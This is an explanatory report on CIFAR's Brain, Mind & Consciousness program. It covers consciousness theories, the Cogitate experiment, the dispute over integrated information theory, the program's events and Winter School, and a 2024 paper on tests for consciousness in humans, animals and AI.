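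Higher-order theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself. In Cleeremans's version, the brain learns to do this. According to Labiomista's *Axel Cleeremans*, it continuously "redescribes" its dealings with itself, the world and other people through unconscious learning. Fleming's version ties consciousness closely to metacognition, and its mathematical form is a "higher-order state space model", according to CIFAR. Fleming uses such models to predict how people's confidence and reports of awareness vary with brain activity.

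Seth works within predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of the signals it receives and corrects its guesses when the signals don't match. What a person perceives is the brain's current best guess. Predictive processing is a general theory of how the brain works, and it doesn't by itself explain which predictions are conscious. Seth connects it to consciousness through the body. In his view, the most basic predictions concern heartbeat, temperature and other things an organism must regulate to stay alive. This helps explain why he looks for consciousness in living systems, although others who accept predictive processing need not.

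Some members contribute evidence that any theory has to accommodate. CIFAR's *Robert Kentridge* lists experiments on attention without awareness, including work on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. If people can attend to something without seeing it consciously, then attention alone is not enough for consciousness. Jablonka has proposed, with Simona Ginsburg, that an open-ended capacity to learn by association marks the point at which consciousness had evolved, which would make many animals conscious.

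### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested two of these theories against each other in a large experiment and published the results in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts and other researchers collect the data. Melloni, Mudrik and Michael Pitts of Reed College led the work, and Dehaene and Tononi helped set the predictions.

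The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for half a second to one and a half seconds. They responded only to certain targets, so the researchers could study what the brain did when someone saw an image without having to act on it. The teams used brain scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside it.

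| What the researchers examined | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The kind of image showed in both, but its orientation only at the back |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity in parts of the back, but almost no second burst at the front |
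| Which areas synchronize | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between the front and the visual areas |

Both theories failed in part. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory because, under that theory, consciousness consists of integration. The missing second burst is a problem for global workspace theory because people presumably notice when an image vanishes, so the workspace ought to register the change.

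Neither failure is decisive. An effect that the researchers didn't detect may still exist, and synchrony between nearby brain areas is difficult to measure. The participants could also see all the images clearly, so the study compared conscious experiences with each other, not with unconscious perception. A supporter of either theory could give up the failed prediction and keep the central idea.

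### The letter of 2023

Cogitate's first results became public in June 2023, and press coverage presented integrated information theory as a leading theory that had done well in a test. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter titled *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. At least four current members of the program signed it. Fleming, Goodale, Owen and Peters were among its ten lead authors. Owen was probably still co-director at the time.

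The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims and that journalists had misled the public about its standing. They also objected to the theory's implications, including that some very simple, inactive systems could be conscious, and worried about the theory's influence on decisions about coma patients, AI and lab-grown brain tissue.

Tononi and colleagues, including Massimini, replied in Nature Neuroscience in 2025 with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* They argued that their critics took a computational view of the mind for granted, whereas their own theory starts from the properties of experience and derives what a physical system must be like to have them. In the same journal, Seth and Alex Gomez-Marin argued against calling the theory pseudoscience, though Seth does not subscribe to it.

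The letter's narrower complaint is easier to defend than its title. Cogitate did test predictions about the brain that one could give up without giving up the theory, but the same is true of the predictions it tested for global workspace theory. "Pseudoscience" is a strange word for a theory whose supporters stated in advance what would count against it and then saw one of their predictions fail in a published test.

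## How do the members work together, and what has come of it?

Fleming, Owen and Peters signed the 2023 letter against integrated information theory. In May 2024, they and Massimini, who later helped to defend the theory, published a paper together on how to test for consciousness. The program's members usually meet twice a year, so the four had regular chances to discuss the subject.

### Meetings and seed funds

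The meetings take place in different parts of the world. Fellows, advisors and Global Scholars present unfinished work and look for projects to do together, according to CIFAR's *Global Scholars Program*. CIFAR encourages scholars to get to know fellows who work in other areas. Sahba Besharati, a scholar in the program from 2021 to 2023, found it "extremely liberating" to have money that did not depend purely on research output, and also valued the mentoring and the work across disciplines. CIFAR chose the quotation for a brochure for applicants, so it was unlikely to be critical.

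CIFAR publishes little about these ordinary meetings and more about special events, such as a Brain Symposium in Toronto. About 40 researchers from different CIFAR programs, in fields ranging from quantum physics to philosophy, met there on March 12 and 13 to look for common ground. According to CIFAR, Sheena Josselyn, then a senior fellow, planned the sessions with members of three other programs. CIFAR uses the program's Azrieli name in its account, so the symposium took place in 2017 or later.

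Members can also apply for seed funds for joint projects with a high risk of failure. This money appears to come mainly from CIFAR's Catalyst Fund. According to its 2024–25 impact report, CIFAR made 73 awards from the fund across the whole organization that year and committed $3.8 million, or about $52,000 per award. CIFAR does not seem to have said how many awards went to Brain, Mind & Consciousness or named a project there that started with one, so it is hard to know how much the seed funds have mattered to this program.

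### The sessions with the extended-reality industry

Between 2018 and 2020, CIFAR held three events to introduce the program's members to companies that work on extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality. Game developers wanted to know what makes a virtual world feel real, and the researchers wanted better tools for studying perception.

The first event was a panel at the 2018 Game Developers Conference in San Francisco, which almost 200 people attended, according to CIFAR's *The Future of VR* (2018). The speakers were two Global Scholars, Craig Chapman and Alona Fyshe, and Jake Stauch, whose company NeuroPlus had developed a light EEG headset for games. Farrow described both scholars as members of the program in *Can virtual reality change the way we understand ourselves?* (2019). CIFAR's current list of the program's former scholars includes Chapman but not Fyshe, so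 she may have belonged to another program.

A workshop followed in New York on May 22 and 23, 2019. Seven of the 22 participants were from CIFAR, including Seth, Trainor and Patel, and most of the others came from companies such as Facebook, Samsung, Nvidia and Electronic Arts. Seth told Farrow that researchers can use virtual reality in the laboratory to give someone a virtual hand, then delay its movements or change its size or color, and see how this affects what the person experiences as their own body.

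CIFAR held the third session online on May 25 and 26, 2020, with 23 participants, nine of them program members. The guests included a game director from Ubisoft, a United Nations official who makes virtual-reality art, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had co-written a code of ethics for the technology. *Neuroscience in XR* (Kung, 2020) summarizes the discussion. In one experiment, people interacted with virtual objects while the researchers slightly altered the visual results of their actions. Changes in timing affected how quickly people became conscious of the objects, but changes in direction did not.

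The participants also discussed a problem for experiments like those with the virtual hand. Some people are more inclined than others to have the experience a situation implies they should have, so they may really feel that a false hand is theirs partly because the setup suggests it. Researchers who ignore this could mistake an effect of suggestion for a general fact about how the brain represents the body.

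The sessions produced published summaries and lists of next steps. *The Future of Neuroscience and VR* (Kung, 2019) describes a proposal that companies share data with researchers while protecting users' privacy, perhaps by making academic versions of their games. Participants at both workshops wanted more research on how virtual reality affects children. According to CIFAR's program page, industry leaders and fellows "are developing more immersive XR experiences", but the page names no product, company or study. Only two of the 15 outside guests in New York, Walter Greenleaf and Brian Schwab, took part again in 2020. The sessions probably gave members some useful contacts and ideas, but there is little sign of lasting joint work.

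### The Winter School

The program's largest regular activity for people outside it is the Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School, for senior doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *CIFAR Winter School in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* describes the foundation's $203,000 grant, which paid for a first school. CIFAR held a school online in January 2022 in partnership with the foundation.

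A second grant, of $1,091,815, runs from August 2022 to July 2027. It was meant to fund five schools, one each December from 2022 to 2026, with about 40 participants each, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR's Brain Mind & Consciousness Program*. This comes to about $218,000 per school, or $5,500 per participant, though the real figures may be lower because the grant also supports the program's other activities.

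Participants attend lectures, work in groups on tasks such as designing an experiment, have lunch with mentors and learn about grant writing and careers. CIFAR pays for their travel and accommodation. Applicants send a CV and 500 words on their research and how the school would help them. CIFAR's staff appear to check only basic eligibility. Members of the program then assess the applications, so they choose these newcomers too, though attending a school does not make anyone a member.

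Global Scholars ran the December 2022 school in Cancun, Mexico. *Fresh perspectives on the science of consciousness* (Do, 2022) lists Besharati, Michael Cohen and Adeel Razi as the school's leaders, with support from Owen and Seth, the co-directors at the time. The lecturers included Olaf Blanke, a neuroscientist from Lausanne, and Nancy Kanwisher, who was then an advisor to the program but was no longer on its list in July 2026. Besharati told Do that academic settings are often too formal for people to feel comfortable sharing their experiences, and that the school was meant to be different.

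The December 2023 school, again in Mexico, covered consciousness in people, animals and machines. CIFAR invited applicants to a 2025 school in Montebello, Canada.

CIFAR scheduled the 2026 school for December 3 to 5 in Nairobi, Kenya, on the theme "Why Consciousness Matters". Participants were to consider why consciousness may have evolved, why people value it in themselves, whether it gives others moral status, and why society needs to get the science right. No report of the event appears to have come out by December 5. The organizers were the three co-directors and the fellows Cleeremans, Fleming, Melloni and Peters. Scholars had organized the school in 2022, but the program had no serving scholars by 2026.

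CIFAR also planned for participants to meet the AI Sentience Scholars, who belong to a separate six-month scheme run by Neuromatch, a US nonprofit. Each scholar works part-time with a mentor on a project about AI and consciousness. The first cohort has ten scholars and 13 mentors, according to Neuromatch's *2026 AI Sentience Scholars Cohort*. Five of the mentors have ties to the CIFAR program: Cleeremans, Fleming and Peters are fellows, and Razi and Guillaume Dumas are former scholars. Fleming's project is on whether language models build a lasting picture of their own abilities, and Razi's is on whether living neurons grown in a dish learn to predict hidden patterns in a simple task.

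Peters is the scheme's scientific director. Longview Philanthropy funds it, according to Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars Program*, so members of the CIFAR program do this work together largely outside that program.

### A joint paper on tests for consciousness

The clearest joint product is *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, a May 2024 paper by Bayne, Seth and colleagues on how scientists could find out which creatures and systems are conscious. All 13 authors listed the program as an affiliation. Ten were still co-directors, fellows or advisors in July 2026: Bayne, Seth, Mudrik, Massimini, Cleeremans, Fleming, Mattingley, Owen, Peters and Malach. The other three were David Menon, a former advisor, and two former Global Scholars, Razi and the philosopher Joshua Shepherd.

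Almost everyone agrees that healthy adults are conscious while awake, but people agree much less about newborns, unresponsive patients, octopuses and AI systems. Bayne and colleagues wanted tests that show whether a system is currently having experiences, and discussed seven existing proposals.

| Test | What researchers do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Command following | Ask someone to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home | Brain activity like that of healthy people doing the same |
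| Narrative comprehension | Play a short film clip or its soundtrack | Brain activity like that of healthy people following the story |
| Sniff test | Present pleasant and unpleasant smells | The person inhales less than when given plain air |
| Perturbational complexity index | Send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the response | A response as complex as in people who are responsive |
| Global effect | Repeat a pattern of sounds, then break it | The brain registers the break in the overall pattern |
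| Unlimited associative learning | Teach an animal about new combinations of stimuli | It learns them flexibly and can reverse what it has learned |
| AI consciousness test | Question an AI system isolated from outside information | It spontaneously uses ideas about inner experience |

Members of the program contributed to several of these. Owen led the 2006 study behind the command-following test, Massimini helped develop the complexity index, and Jablonka, who is not an author of the paper, helped propose the learning test.

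The framework compares tests on four dimensions. The first is the population a test applies to. The second is specificity, which is high when few unconscious systems pass, and the third is sensitivity, which is high when few conscious systems fail. The fourth, "rational confidence", is how good the reasons are for believing the estimates of specificity and sensitivity.

Command following shows why all four matter. In brain-injured patients, the test has high specificity, because it is hard to see how someone could imagine tennis on request without being conscious. Its sensitivity is lower, since a conscious patient may not hear or understand the request. In AI systems the pattern is nearly reversed, because a language model can follow commands whether or not it is conscious. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence of consciousness in such a system.

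### How to check a test

Bayne and colleagues considered three ways to estimate specificity and sensitivity without an established test to compare against.

Researchers can argue that a new test is a variant of one that people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they have reason to accept that a patient who imagines playing tennis on request is conscious too. This argument works only for populations in which people already trust the original test.

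Researchers can also derive a test from a theory of consciousness. But scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and most theories are about adult humans, so it is often unclear what they imply for anything else. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they use a theory to justify a test and then use the test to support the theory.

The authors preferred an approach they called the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a category that exists in nature and not just in how people choose to group things, as gold is. If consciousness is a natural kind, conscious systems share some underlying feature, and researchers can gradually close in on it:

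1. They give several tests to adults who can say what they experience, and put more trust in tests that agree.
2. They give these tests, and perhaps new ones, to a population close to those adults, such as people under sedation.
3. They check which tests still agree, and revise how far they trust each one, including for the original adults.
4. They repeat the process with populations that are less like those adults.

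Bayne and colleagues compared this with the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, but now use thermometers to correct that sense. Bayne has similarly described the ideal as a device that could be pointed at anything, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can we measure consciousness*.

Tests will sometimes conflict. A patient might imagine tennis on request but show no sign of following a story. The authors recommended Bayesian reasoning, which means working out how likely each result would be if the patient were conscious and if not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of conscious patients and 2 percent of unconscious ones pass the tennis test, while 60 percent of conscious patients and 95 percent of unconscious ones fail the story test. A doctor who started at even odds should end up about 90 percent confident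 that this patient is conscious, provided the tests err independently. The method is difficult to apply because nobody knows the real percentages.

### What the paper says about each population

Unresponsive patients are the most promising group to test after healthy adults, because some later regain full consciousness and researchers can check whether the test identified them. For infants, researchers have no equally clear outcome to check, although they have already used the global effect test on infants and fetuses.

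For animals, much depends on how researchers measure closeness to adult humans. A newborn baby is closer by ancestry, but an adult octopus might be closer in some of its mental abilities. The authors did not choose between these kinds of closeness, but hoped that research would eventually show which one matters.

They placed AI systems furthest out, together with neural organoids (clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) and xenobots (tiny synthetic organisms built from animal cells). Scientists can try a test on these before they finish validating it in people and animals, but results from the human cases should carry more weight. Organoids and xenobots would fit the "synthetic biological systems" in the program's 2026 aims.

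### Objections and responses

The most serious objection, which the authors raised themselves, is that consciousness in other systems may rest on something quite different from what produces it in humans. A method that starts from adult humans would then find only humanlike consciousness. The authors answered that any method has to start from agreed cases, and that there is no evidence yet of more than one underlying kind of consciousness. They also pointed out that measures of brain complexity have worked well across sleep, anesthesia and coma. This is encouraging for patients, but all the evidence comes from humans, so it does little to answer the objection for octopuses or computers.

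*All animals are conscious in their own way*, a response published later in 2024, contrasts this search for markers with a "universal consciousness hypothesis", the idea that every animal is conscious. If that is right, scientists should ask what each animal's experience is like, not whether it has any. Organoids and AI would still need to be tested for consciousness, because the hypothesis covers only animals.

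Peters, one of the paper's authors, has identified another weakness in the natural kind strategy. Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars* describes a project, mentored by Peters, to turn the strategy into a simple formal model. According to the description, the strategy is influential but "remains largely conceptual" because nobody has specified how to represent similarity between populations or how to update confidence as evidence comes in. Until someone does, two laboratories could apply the same four steps to the same data and reach different conclusions.

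By March 2026, the citation database Scopus had counted 55 papers citing Bayne and colleagues. Their paper is a review article and reports no new data, although CIFAR called it a "global study" in its impact report, which could suggest an experiment in many countries.

### The review of 2025

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth published *Consciousness science*, their survey of the field, in Frontiers in Science on October 30, 2025. All three listed the program among their affiliations. Lucina Uddin, who was a Global Scholar in the program from 2018 to 2020, edited the article, and Anthony Hudetz and Thomas Metzinger reviewed it.

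Their main claim is that the field is moving from looking for brain activity that accompanies consciousness to testing theories that might explain it, but that the tests have so far been weak. They cited a count of more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, far more than the 22 theories in the 2024 paper because it included almost everything anyone had proposed. They also cited an analysis, co-written by Mudrik and Melloni, of published experiments. Only 35 percent of the experiments were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7 percent tested more than one theory, and 15 percent ended up challenging a theory.

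The three authors recommended more adversarial collaborations, like the Cogitate experiment, and more large studies across several laboratories. They also wanted researchers to pay closer attention to what experiences are like, and to use more lifelike experiments, possibly with extended reality. They thought a reliable test for consciousness would be a key development. Even a partial explanation of consciousness would affect medicine, law, animal welfare and how people think about AI.

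### How much credit belongs to the program?

CIFAR can fairly take credit for the events. Its staff convened the extended-reality sessions and its members run the Winter School, though the Templeton World Charity Foundation pays for much of the school.

There is also good reason to credit the program with the 2024 paper. The authors thanked it for support and named no other funder, and it is hard to see what else would have brought together these 13 people from several disciplines and countries. But the credit extends only to the framework, since some of the tests are older than the program. Bayne, Seth and Massimini had already written a paper together in 2020, on whether consciousness could persist in brain tissue cut off from the world. All three were members by then, so the program may have helped with that paper too.

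There is less evidence of the program's effect on the 2025 review. The authors' affiliations show that they were members, but not that membership changed what they wrote. Members also work together with funding from other organizations, as in the Neuromatch scheme, and most of CIFAR's members in Canada hold grants from the federal research councils.

CIFAR's own statistics do not show how much of its members' work it made possible. Its impact report lists 2,211 publications by 355 researchers in 2024–25, but not all of these necessarily depended on CIFAR. According to the same report, 95 percent of its researchers say CIFAR has shaped their ideas and the direction of their research. This is better evidence of influence, though it comes from people CIFAR supports and covers all its programs together. The report also lists a citation rate for members' work that is 3.6 times the average in their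 fields, but much of that difference would probably exist without CIFAR, because it invites people who already have international reputations.
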